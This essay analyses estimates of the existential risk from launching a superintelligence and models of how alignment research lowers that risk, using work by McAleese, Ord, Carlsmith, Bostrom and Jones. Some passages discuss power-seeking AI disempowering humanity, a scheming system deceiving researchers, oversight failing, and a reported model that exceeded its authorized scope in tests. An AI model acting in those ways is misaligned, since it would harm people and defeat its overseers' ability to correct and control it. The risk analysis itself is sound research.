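The 90% figure assumes no alignment work, but people had worked on alignment for years before McAleese made his estimate. To estimate the risk in 2022, he used 90% as an upper bound and Ord's 10% as a lower bound. Ord's figure allowed for a century of serious effort, and researchers had done only "a limited amount" of that by 2022, so the risk should have been higher than 10%. It should also have been lower than 90%, since the work done so far had presumably helped. McAleese settled on 50%, which he considered good enough for comparing risks that differ by several orders of magnitude.

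McAleese gives no reason for choosing 50% over 30% or 75%. That figure is the midpoint between 10% and 90%, both in percentage points and in odds (1 to 9 and 9 to 1). But someone who thinks in orders of magnitude, as he does when he compares risks, would more naturally take the geometric mean, √(0.10 × 0.90), which is 30%. Choosing a figure within the range requires a view about how much of the necessary work people had done by 2022.

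McAleese's numbers are hard to reconcile. He guessed that further research would lower the risk by about one percentage point a year, so removing the remaining 50 points would take about fifty years. Yet his estimate implies that fewer researchers had already removed 40 points before 2022. At one point a year, even twenty years of earlier work would have lowered the risk only from 90% to 70%. Sharply diminishing returns could explain the difference, but he expected the growing number of researchers and the increasing relevance of their work to cancel those out. A reader who accepts his 90% ceiling and his rate of progress should probably choose a starting estimate above 50%.

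### What Ord's 10% measures

The problem with the lower end of the bracket, Ord's 10%, is that it allows for the chance that nobody ever launches a superintelligence, whereas the 90% and the 50% both assume that somebody has. In two expert surveys, respondents estimated how likely a very bad outcome would be once human-level machine intelligence existed. The average answer was 18% in one survey, and the median was 5% in the other. McAleese lists these results beside Ord's 10% as if all three were estimates of the same probability.

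Dividing Ord's figure by the chance that somebody builds the AI makes it comparable. Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI agents had about a one in two chance of outperforming humans in almost every task within the century. An AI that nobody builds can't cause a catastrophe, so the risk given that it is built is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. This matches the one in five that Ord has given for the risk if AGI is developed this century. The result could be somewhat higher for superintelligence, because it is less likely than AGI to be built and the divisor would therefore be smaller.

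After the correction, 10% is still a valid lower limit, since anything above 20% is also above 10%. But it is a loose one, which lowers any estimate placed at the midpoint of the range.

A figure for today also has to remove Ord's assumption that humanity will put more effort into reducing the risks. He wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher under business as usual, with concern and resources staying where they were. He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected people to remove before the trigger was pulled. His estimate of one in six for all existential risks together corresponds to the one remaining bullet, so business as usual would mean about one in three. If AI's part of the risk also doubles, it becomes 20% over the century, and 40% given that somebody builds the AI. Doubling AI's part is a guess, because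 Ord's comparison covers all the risks together. Business as usual also includes decades of research at the old pace, which would not have happened if superintelligence were built today, so on Ord's view the risk from an immediate launch should be above 40%.

The table keeps McAleese's ceiling of 90% and shows where the middle of the bracket falls with each lower limit.

| Lower limit | Midpoint in percentage points | Midpoint in odds | Geometric mean |
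|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as McAleese used it | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 20%, given that the AI is built | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| 40%, also without the extra effort | 65% | 71% | 60% |

The estimate rises under every rule, but the choice of rule matters about as much as the correction. I would not rely much on the exact lower limit either. Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means about 3% to 30%. Dividing by one half gives 7% to 60% before any allowance for effort.

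It is also unclear which catastrophes the 10% includes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five candidates:

- an AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want
- an AI that is trying but makes a catastrophic mistake
- an AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- an AI that pursues what people believe they value, which differs from what they truly value
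- a system with no goals of its own that does damage as a by-product, for instance by destabilizing nuclear strategy

Ord's discussion mostly concerns an AI that seizes control. He mentions misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as other threats, but doesn't make clear whether his figure covers them. If it doesn't, the total risk from launching a superintelligence is higher still.

### Multiplying premises

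McAleese's method requires one judgement about a whole future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the judgement into six premises about what would happen by 2070. The premises concern "APS systems", which have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and understands what it could do with more power. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

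| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | What changes for a superintelligence built today |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | True by assumption |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | No longer needed, since somebody has built one |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Depends on today's methods alone |
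| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Less time for earlier accidents to serve as warnings |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | The system is stronger than an APS system has to be |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Much the same |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

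Leaving out the first two premises gives the risk once somebody has built such a system, which is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 9.9%. The original estimate of 5% was about half that because it allowed for the possibility that nobody would build APS systems or have much reason to. If the 2022 revision left those two premises unchanged, the risk once such a system is built would be more than 19%.

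This figure still doesn't apply to a launch today, because Carlsmith was thinking of systems that might arrive as late as 2070. He remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling their objectives. He gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because he expects many warning shots first, which would give people a chance to respond. He also thinks people might contain increasingly severe failures through product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A superintelligence launched this month would arrive before most of that had happened. Someone who accepted the structure of his argument but raised the third, fourth and fifth premises to 80%, 85% and 75% would get a risk of 48%. Those three numbers are invented, but they don't seem excessive for a system far more capable than the ones he had in mind. The risk should also be adjusted downward somewhat,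 because the fourth premise covers every APS system deployed over several decades and a single launch offers fewer chances for something to go wrong.

The usual objection to this method is that a long chain of premises biases the product downwards, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People find it hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, then alignment would have gone badly and society would have failed to respond to the warnings, so the chance of total disempowerment should be much higher than it seems now. People also hesitate to give any premise a probability close to one, so each extra premise lowers the answer. Three premises at 80% each give 51%, and six give 26%. The conclusion can also come true in a way that the premises leave out. For example, someone might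 build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith discusses all of these problems and adds a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises. He replies that compressing an argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. This is a weak check because he tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions. When he entered low and high values for the original six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

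The argument about a launch on a stated date has fewer premises, so their number matters less. The problem with imagining earlier premises as true remains, and may be worse, because the third, fourth and fifth premises all depend on how good today's alignment methods are. Someone who learned that those methods had failed at the third step should assign considerably higher probabilities to the fourth and fifth premises.

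Carlsmith also gives two reasons his figure might be too high. The first is that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and the second is that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. The first reason is somewhat weaker if we assume that somebody has built a superintelligence, because that part of the picture is then given. The second applies to nearly everyone who has published a figure.

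### Counting ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with how humanity might survive and describe four stories. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science proves too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some AIs do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

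The total risk depends on how likely each story is to succeed if the previous ones have failed. If that chance is 50% at every stage, a technical plateau saves humanity in 50% of cases, a ban in a further 25%, alignment in 12.5% and oversight in 6.25%. These add up to 93.75%, which leaves a 6.25% risk. Cappelen and colleagues reach the same answer by multiplying the four chances of failure (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

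They do the calculation for several imaginary people, whose estimates of the total risk are in the second column below. For the last column, I removed both plateaus, since neither can prevent a catastrophe once a superintelligence exists, and kept the same chances for alignment and oversight.

| Imaginary person | Risk in the paper | Risk once somebody has built the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (each story 90% likely to work) | 0.01% | 1% |
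| Moderate optimist (50% each) | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan (alignment 50%, oversight 40%) | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan (alignment 20%, oversight 10%) | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist (10% each) | 65.6% | 81% |

The estimates range from 0.01% to about 66%. For someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, the paper reports a total risk of 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

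Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and argue that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that even someone who thinks a plateau is 80% likely needs a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works in the remaining cases to keep the risk down to 5% (0.20 × 0.25). This is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but we can't use it to decide which of the other people in the table is right.

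Removing the plateaus quadruples the moderate optimist's risk estimate, because most of that person's apparent confidence came from expecting that nobody would build the AI. The remaining calculation is the formula from the first section without its branch for an aligned AI.

An estimate for a particular date would need other changes as well. The paper looks a few thousand years ahead, and much of its case against oversight depends on small risks accumulating over that time. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing control adds up to 95% over three thousand years but only 0.5% over five. Someone interested in what happens soon after a launch therefore has more reason to be hopeful about oversight. But a launch today would have to rely on today's alignment and monitoring, without any research that people might do over the next few centuries.

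The figure also depends on what counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues treat extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but they don't include AI systems taking political control. Their alignment story requires only that AIs do not aim to destroy people, so it includes a version in which humanity flourishes in something like a wildlife refuge. If losing most of humanity's potential counts as a catastrophe, some of these survival stories are catastrophes, and the risk in the last column should be higher.

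The authors think that starting from survival puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to say which story they believe. That may help a discussion, but the approach has the same bias as Carlsmith's chain, because every additional way to survive lowers the estimated risk. A fifth story with a 10% chance of success would lower the pessimist's risk estimate from 66% to 59%. The effect is modest with only two stories left after a launch.

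### The figure in late 2026

An estimate for 2022 needs updating for 2026. McAleese's rate of one point a year would lower his 50% to 46%, but that update relies only on his assumption about progress. The new estimate should also take into account what people have learned since 2022.

An estimate might change because the risk itself changed or because researchers learned more about it. Ord illustrates both with climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*. Efforts to cut carbon emissions have kept them lower than they would have been, which reduced the risk. Scientists also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon, which showed that the worst outcomes had been less likely all along. Similarly, alignment work since 2022 may have made a launch safer, or researchers may have discovered that a launch in 2022 would have been safer or more dangerous than they believed.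 Today's figure should include both kinds of change, but a discovery about the old risk doesn't show that another year of alignment work would lower the risk further.

When Ord revisited his book about four years after it came out, he found reasons both to lower and to raise his estimate of the risk. Language models had replaced game-playing agents trained to defeat an opponent as the leading systems. They had read a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining challenge was to make them care about it. They were also not agents by nature, so the takeover scenario in his book didn't directly apply to them. But he expected that people would be able to make powerful agents out of them, and companies have since done so, which removes much of this second reassurance. He saw the race between developers as a reason for more concern. By 2023 it involved some of the largest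 companies on Earth, and the AI laboratories depended on corporate partners who wanted products quickly.

Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that legible chains of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, were an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He thought research that made this reasoning unreadable in exchange for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done. This reason for a lower figure therefore applies only if the builder keeps the reasoning legible. Ord was less happy with the models' answers, which he thought developers optimize to be convincing. He said humanity had not established that creating superintelligence would be safe, and he favoured a moratorium.

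His median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, although he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. Someone with that forecast who gives a risk "if it is built this century" is mostly thinking about AI launched a decade or more from now, so the one in five derived from *The Precipice* can't serve as his estimate for 2026.

In September 2026, developers' own tests provided evidence on both sides. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". That month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

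A company can reasonably rate an existing model's risk "low" even if p0 is high. The model may have good aims, lack the ability to do great harm, or be watched closely enough for people to stop it. Only good aims would be much comfort in a superintelligence, and even they might not survive the training needed to make the model that capable. McAleese could consistently dismiss the danger from GPT-3 and still give even odds of catastrophe from a superintelligence, because only GPT-3's lack of ability had reassured him.

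How far the rating should move an estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely the rating is if the same methods would also produce a safe superintelligence than if they would not. Suppose someone starts at a 50% risk of catastrophe and thinks the rating is twice as likely if the methods would produce a safe one. The odds of catastrophe then fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which is a risk of 33%. If the rating is only 1.1 times as likely, the risk falls to 48%. I think the smaller change is closer to right, because a superintelligence that would turn on people once it had the chance might well be developed from models that passed every test people could safely run.

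GPT-6.1 Astra's failure is in one respect better evidence than a pass would have been. If a developer's methods can't reliably keep a weaker model within its limits, there is little reason to expect them to restrain a stronger one, whereas methods that work on the weaker model may still fail later. But an AI that exceeds its authority may be overeager to finish a task rather than hostile, and the developer may know how to correct the fault by the next version. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is an encouraging sign about the company, but it doesn't change p0.

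Together, the two results shouldn't move a 50% estimate by more than a few points, but they do show that it matters who builds the superintelligence. In the same month, one company considered its new model's misalignment risk low and another considered its own model unfit for release. Superintelligences built with these two companies' methods could carry quite different risks, and one built by a rushed competitor could be riskier than either.

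### What a statement of the figure needs

A defensible estimate therefore needs more than a percentage. It should specify the date, who builds the system (which matters for the reasons above), and whether the builder releases it at once or studies it first. It should define the catastrophe clearly enough to settle whether a takeover with survivors counts, and how long after the launch a disaster can still be attributed to it. It also needs a range, with reasons that another person could dispute.

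If a leading AI company finished a superintelligence in October 2026 with its current training methods and released it immediately, for example, the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose most of its potential as a result is between 30% and 90%. The lower end comes from a 50% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that people would fail to stop a misaligned system (0.50 × 0.60). The upper end comes from a 95% chance of misalignment and a 95% chance that misalignment would lead to catastrophe (0.95 × 0.95). Readers who disagree with the range can dispute these inputs, for instance by arguing that people would be more likely to stop a misaligned system, or that a company would have no hope of stopping one.

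The launch would either end in catastrophe or not, but a range of probabilities can show how far someone's estimate might move. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A reader of *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* similarly took Ord's factor of three to mean how far Ord thought new information could move him. On this reading, someone who gives 30% to 90% can still make decisions using a single best guess, perhaps 60%, while recognizing that a good argument about training or oversight could shift it by 30 points.

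## The curves used to describe how the risk falls

The effect of another year of alignment work depends on P(t), the risk at launch for each possible launch date. An estimate of today's risk gives only one point on this curve. Nobody can measure P(t), so authors choose a curve that fits their general view of how research progresses.

### A straight line

The simplest choice is a straight line. McAleese starts at 50% and takes off one percentage point a year:

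$$P(t) = 0.50 - 0.01\,t$$

He writes that a year of research would lower the risk by about "1%", but he must mean percentage points, because he treats this as equivalent to solving the problem in about 50 years. By "solved" he means a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If he had meant 1% of the remaining risk, reaching that level would take more than 600 years.

The line is straight because he expected more researchers and more relevant work to offset diminishing returns, although each extra researcher might contribute less. The work should become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that its builders will use the techniques they study.

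As a fallback, he argued that even if progress is uneven, "the average rate of progress will still be linear". This is only trivially true, because any curve that falls from 50% to zero in fifty years falls by one point a year on average. A person deciding whether to wait one more year needs to know how fast the risk is falling at that point. With the same average, the risk could fall by six points in the first year and by almost nothing in the fiftieth.

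A reviewer of the project objected to the straight line. He said he would be very surprised if cutting the risk from 50% to 49% took about as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, even with more researchers, unless their number grew exponentially. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated diminishing returns, and later added an exponentially falling curve to his graph alongside the line.

To illustrate the reviewer's point, suppose each unit of research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Going from 50% to 49% removes one-fiftieth of the risk, while going from 2% to 1% removes half of it. The second step takes about 34 times as much work (ln 2 ÷ ln(50/49) ≈ 34), so researchers would have to do about 34 times as much in that later year as in the first to keep the risk falling in a straight line.

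That is possible, because the two years are 48 years apart, and a field that grows by 8% a year becomes about 40 times as large in that time. If the field grew steadily at that rate, the risk would fall faster than the line throughout. The objection is therefore a good one against McAleese's argument, which leaves out how much the field has to grow, but it doesn't show that the line is too optimistic. The line could be reasonable for a field that keeps growing for half a century.

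A straight line also has to stop at year 50, since the probability would be negative after that. Its last few years are the least believable. The risk halves between years 48 and 49, then falls by another 90% in about 11 months, even though the remaining problems should be the ones nobody had managed to solve in decades.

### The same fraction every year

Bostrom, like Binder before him, assumes that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year:

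$$P(t) = p_0\,e^{-rt} = p_0\,(1-g)^t$$

The curve has diminishing returns because the risk falls by fewer percentage points as time passes. It never reaches zero. The time needed to bring the risk down to any target P* is ln(p0/P*) ÷ r, which is easy to calculate.

When this formula is applied to McAleese's figures, with r = 0.02, the risk falls from 50% to 49% in the first year, as it does on his line. But it takes about 311 years (ln(500) ÷ 0.02) to reach 1 in 1,000, compared with about 50 years on the line. When the line reaches zero, the risk on the exponential curve is still 18%.

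One can also fit the exponential curve to the end of the straight line instead of the beginning. To reach 1 in 1,000 in fifty years, the risk has to fall by about 12% a year, which would remove nearly six percentage points in the first year. McAleese described two ways to estimate progress, extrapolating from what a single year achieves and starting from the time needed to solve the whole problem. The two answers he treated as equivalent agree only on a straight line. On an exponential curve, the yearly estimate implies three centuries of work, while the fifty-year estimate implies progress six times as fast.

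Bostrom tries rates of decline from zero to 99% a year and calls 10% "moderate". At that rate the risk halves every 6.6 years and takes 59 years to fall from 50% to 1 in 1,000. This is close to McAleese's fifty years, but after ten years the risk is 17% on Bostrom's exponential curve and 40% on McAleese's straight line.

The main reason to prefer the exponential is that it needs only one number besides the starting risk. Its weakness is that it assumes the remaining risk is always equally easy to reduce by a given fraction. Removing a tenth of the risk takes one year whether the risk is 50% or 0.5%, although researchers will have dealt with the easy problems long before it falls to 0.5%. A growing field could make up for the harder problems that remain, as it could on the straight line, but then the constant r depends on how fast the field grows.

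The exponential can also mislead when the starting risk is close to certainty. If a superintelligence built today had ten independent flaws, each with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe (the numbers are invented), the total risk would be 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. If researchers fixed one flaw in a year, the risk would still be 99.0%, whereas an exponential curve that falls 10% a year would put it at 89%. The risk would still be 92% after five fixes, then fall faster, to 64% with two flaws left and 40% with one.

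This gives a curve that is flat at the top and steep later. Someone who thinks today's risk is above 95% because many separate things would go wrong should therefore expect the first years of work to lower it very little, even if the research is going well. The risk would fall faster at the start if one central problem caused all the danger and each year of research had some chance of solving it.

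### When nobody knows how much work is needed

Neither curve says anything about how hard alignment is. A different approach starts there. Suppose that alignment requires some total amount of work D, and that a superintelligence built before people have done that much causes a catastrophe, while one built afterwards doesn't. If D were known, the risk would stay at 100% and then drop to zero. Since nobody knows D, the risk after an amount of work E is the probability that more than E is needed:

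$$P(E) = \Pr(D > E)$$

The shape of the curve then depends only on how a person spreads their belief over the possible values of D. In 2014, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggested a simple way to do this for one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. We may not know the difficulty of such problems even to within a factor of ten, whereas people can estimate the cost of a task like giving every child a laptop fairly well.

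The proposal is to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. If D could be anywhere from x to y, the probability density at D is 1/(D ln(y/x)), so that the range from 1,000 to 10,000 gets as much probability as the range from 10,000 to 100,000. Adding up the density from E to y gives the risk:

$$P(E) = \int_E^y \frac{dD}{D\,\ln(y/x)} = \frac{\ln(y/E)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Suppose, for example, that the required work lies between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, a range of four orders of magnitude. The risk is then 100% after 1,000 researcher-years, 75% after 10,000, 50% after 100,000, 25% after a million and zero after 10 million. Each tenfold increase in work removes 25 percentage points of risk, and each doubling removes about 7.5.

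Each extra researcher-year therefore lowers the risk by less than the one before. In the example, one more researcher-year lowers the risk by about 1 in 92,000 after 10,000 researcher-years of work, and by about 1 in 920,000 after 100,000. A field that has done 100,000 researcher-years of work and adds 10,000 a year would need ten years to lower the risk from 50% to 42.5%, another twenty to reach 35% and another forty to reach 27%.

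But if the total amount of work ever done grows exponentially, each doubling takes the same time and the risk falls in a straight line. In the example, the risk falls by one point a year if the total grows by 9.7% a year. McAleese's reviewer stated this condition, which makes it possible to check the vague idea that growth and diminishing returns cancel out. For the risk to fall from 50% to zero, the total would have to become 100 times as large.

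The model's results depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the upper end were a billion researcher-years instead of 10 million, the risk after 100,000 would be 67% instead of 50%. If only the lower end changed, from 1,000 to 10, the risk would be 33%. People have little basis for choosing either end, so the formula is not a sound way to set the starting risk. It is more useful for showing how an existing risk estimate might change with more work.

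It also assumes that catastrophe is certain with too little work and impossible with enough. The formula from the first section relaxes this assumption. If a misaligned system leads to catastrophe 80% of the time and an aligned one 5% of the time, the risk is 0.05 + 0.75 × Pr(D > E), and each doubling lowers it by 5.6 percentage points instead of 7.5.

The curve also depends on whether people would recognize a solution. The Global Priorities Project points out that if they would, and haven't seen one after z units of work, then D must be greater than z. They should rule out everything below z and spread the probability over what is left. In the example, 100,000 researcher-years without success leave only two orders of magnitude, so the next tenfold increase in work has a 50% chance of bringing the solution. But launching at that point would mean certain catastrophe, since people would know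 that the problem was unsolved.

An estimate of 50% for a launch today therefore makes sense in this model only if people can't tell whether they have already done enough. That is fairly realistic for alignment, because methods that would make a superintelligence safe may look just like methods that would fail. With fusion, by contrast, people can see whether a reactor produces cheap electricity.

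The Global Priorities Project also considers a Pareto distribution. If people have done an amount of work z so far without recognizable success, the chance that the total needed is more than E is (z/E)^α, where α describes how quickly the chance falls. With α = 0.5, each doubling of the total work done removes 29% of the remaining probability. This curve never reaches zero, unlike the logarithmic one, which reaches zero at a guessed upper limit and is meant only for the middle of the range.

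Other information can also change the curve's shape. For instance, if one part of the work is predictable and takes at least 1,000 units, doing less than that can't lower the risk. If there is a slow but dependable method that takes 100,000 units, the risk might decline gently and then fall sharply as the total amount of work approaches that number.

### Many problems instead of one

Alignment may be a field of many separate problems rather than a single problem of unknown size. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that actual progress, not just expected progress, would then be roughly logarithmic in the work done. If a field has about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as problems that take 100 to 1,000, solving the harder group takes about ten times as much work. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, both groups bring the same benefit, so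 each tenfold increase in total work yields roughly the same gain.

This result doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easiest. In a simple model by Cotton-Barratt, they know nothing about the problems' difficulty and work on all of them at once. The model has 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the previous one. If returns were strictly logarithmic, extra work would be half as useful after 2,000 units as after 1,000, but in the model its usefulness falls by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, close to the 2 expected from logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and alignment may well be near its beginning.

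The more serious problem is the step from solved problems to lower risk. The argument applies to benefits that add up, as when an industry makes a series of separate improvements to a product. Safety can be different. Fixing half of the ten flaws above is half the work but lowers the risk by only seven points. One sub-problem may also contain nearly all the difficulty, so that solving the others barely helps. The argument gives a reason to expect knowledge about alignment to grow logarithmically, but the risk could fall more slowly at first and faster later.

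### Progress that speeds up and then slows down

Bostrom's more detailed model allows the rate to change. He divides the future into phases, each with its own rate, and multiplies the reductions together:

$$P(t) = p_0 \exp\Big(-\sum_k r_k\,\Delta t_k\Big)$$

Here r_k is the continuous rate in phase k, and Δt_k is the time spent in that phase by date t. With one phase, this is the ordinary exponential.

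Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and deployment, which Bostrom splits into four parts. Phase 2a is the burst of progress he expects once researchers have the real system. In 2b, they have used up the most obvious opportunities, but advanced AI tools still help. By 2c, the advantage of having the system roughly balances the shortage of tractable problems. Phase 2d consists of fundamental research, or the development of new architectures, and goes on indefinitely.

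The table follows one of his eight scenarios. The lengths and yearly rates are his, and the last column applies them to a starting risk of 50%.

| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AGI) | 10 years | 5% | 29.9% |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 20.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 15.6% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 12.1% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | 0.1% after another 237 years |

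In phase 2a the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year, but the phase lasts less than four months and so removes only 30% of the risk. Phases 2a and 2b together remove nearly half the risk in 1.3 years. Removing that much at the phase 1 rate would take almost thirteen years.

The risk therefore no longer depends only on the launch date. Suppose the launch is 6.3 years from now, with 5% progress a year before AGI. If AGI arrives after five years and its developer spends the next 1.3 years studying it, the risk falls from 50% to 20%. If AGI arrives after 6.3 years and its developer releases it at once, the risk falls only to 36%. A single curve P(t) can't represent both cases, so anyone who draws one has to assume when AGI arrives and how long its developer waits.

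McAleese also expected alignment work to become more useful as superintelligence approached, but he assumed this would happen gradually and included it in his straight line. A sharp jump seems more plausible if the final system is very different from its predecessors. If it only slightly improves on a model that researchers have studied for years, much of the jump will already have happened by the time it is finished.

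Bostrom gives sensible reasons for the order of the phases but no evidence for the rates. The burst also depends on whether researchers can learn the truth about the system. If the system is scheming, they could spend the 1.3 years gaining confidence without making the launch any safer. AI tools would help only if researchers could trust their results.

The schedule doesn't depend on how dangerous the system is, which is also questionable. In a version with safety tests, Bostrom treats seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. At each date, safety work lowers all of them by the same fraction. But if a system would be 99% likely to cause a catastrophe, that is probably because alignment is hard, in which case progress should be slower too.

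### Risk that no amount of work removes

All the curves so far come as close to zero as one likes if people work long enough. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a Stanford economist's study of how much of national income should go to making AI safer, they don't. The probability of extinction depends on the amount x that each of N people spends:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

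Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The second term falls exponentially as spending rises. The first term doesn't change, so the risk can never fall below (1 − φ)δ0.

Jones sets the baseline risk δ0 at 1% and φ at one half, which gives a floor of 0.5%. He sets the effectiveness by assuming that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a ten-year period. Spending 1% of GDP every year until then would lower the risk from 1% to 0.97%. Spending 15.8%, which he calculates is the best level for this baseline, would lower it to about 0.67%.

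His 1% isn't an estimate of p0, because it covers a danger that may arise over the next decade or so, not a launch that has definitely happened. He also describes his range of 0% to 2% as relatively conservative. But the function works for any starting figure. With p0 at 50% and φ at 0.9, the floor is 5%. For the risk to fall from 50% to McAleese's 1 in 1,000, work would have to be able to remove at least 99.8% of it.

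The risk seems likely to have a floor below which alignment work cannot reduce it. An aligned superintelligence could obey a reckless owner, and there may be no way to align a superintelligence at all. The Global Priorities Project has said that the difficulty model assumes the task is possible. Someone who doubts this can multiply the model's chance of success by the probability that the task is possible. If misalignment means catastrophe, a 10% chance that alignment is impossible means the risk cannot fall below about 10%.

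Nobody knows how high the floor is, so Jones tries every value of φ from 0 to 1 with equal weight. His floor is the risk that remains however much people spend within a limited period. Some research takes decades regardless of funding, because one result has to come before the next. A century of work might remove risk that no budget could remove in ten years, so the floor could be much higher for a launch in 2036 than for one in 2126.

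### Averaging over easy and hard worlds

A person who doesn't know how hard alignment is should average the risk over the possibilities. The averaged curve has a different shape from the individual curves. As an invented example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with the risk falling by 20% a year, or hard, with the risk falling by 1% a year, and the risk starts at 50% in both cases. The last column shows the risk if one instead averages the two rates first and uses a single exponential curve falling by 10.5% a year.

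| Years from now | Easy world | Hard world | Average risk | Single curve at 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 49.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 47.5% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 45.2% | 25.3% | 16.5% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 40.9% | 20.7% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 30.3% | 15.1% | 0.2% |

The average and the single curve are equal in the first year, but after fifty years the average risk is about 75 times the risk on the single curve. The average drops quickly while the easy world is improving. Once the easy world is nearly safe, almost all the remaining risk comes from the hard world, where progress is slow. The average takes about 550 years to reach 1 in 1,000, although the easy world reaches it in 28.

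This happens for any mixture of exponential curves with different rates. If world i has probability w_i, starting risk p_i and rate r_i, the average risk is

$$\bar P(t) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i\,e^{-r_i t}$$

The average risk falls at a proportional rate equal to an average of the rates r_i, with each world weighted by the risk it still contributes. Worlds with fast progress soon contribute very little, so the weight shifts to the slow ones. The overall rate therefore falls towards the slowest r_i, even though research doesn't slow down in any world.

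The effect starts sooner if the starting risk is also higher where alignment is harder. If the easy world starts at 20% and the hard one at 80%, the average is still 50%, but it falls by only 4.8% in the first year instead of 10.5%, because most of the risk is in the hard world from the beginning. Bostrom's seven starting risks also average 50%, but they all fall at the same rates, so their average falls by the same fraction as each of them and doesn't flatten in this way.

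Several of the other curves are averages of this kind. Jones's function averages a case where spending works, with probability φ, and a case where it does nothing, with probability 1 − φ. The logarithmic curve averages over worlds in which the risk drops suddenly from 100% to zero, each at a different amount of work. If the possible rates follow a gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive quantities, the average falls as a power law in the long run, much like the Pareto case.

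The averaged curve gives the risk someone should expect based on what they know today, and they may learn more later. After ten years of research the average is 25%, but the risk is about 5% if that research shows the problem is easy and 45% if it shows the problem is hard. The averaged curve is right for someone who must fix a launch date now. Someone who can wait for evidence can do better than any fixed date, as long as the evidence distinguishes an easy problem from one that only looks easy.

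### How long the choice takes to matter

The next table shows four curves that start at 50% and fall by about one point in the first year. The curve with a floor levels off at 25%. The logarithmic curve falls 25 points for each tenfold increase in total work, as in the earlier example. It assumes that people keep working at a steady pace and have already done about ten years' worth of work at that pace.

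| Curve | Risk after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Time until the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40 years |
| Exponential | 41% | 18% | 7% | 80 years |
| Exponential with a floor | 42% | 28% | 25% | Never |
| Logarithmic | 43% | 31% | 24% | About 400 years |

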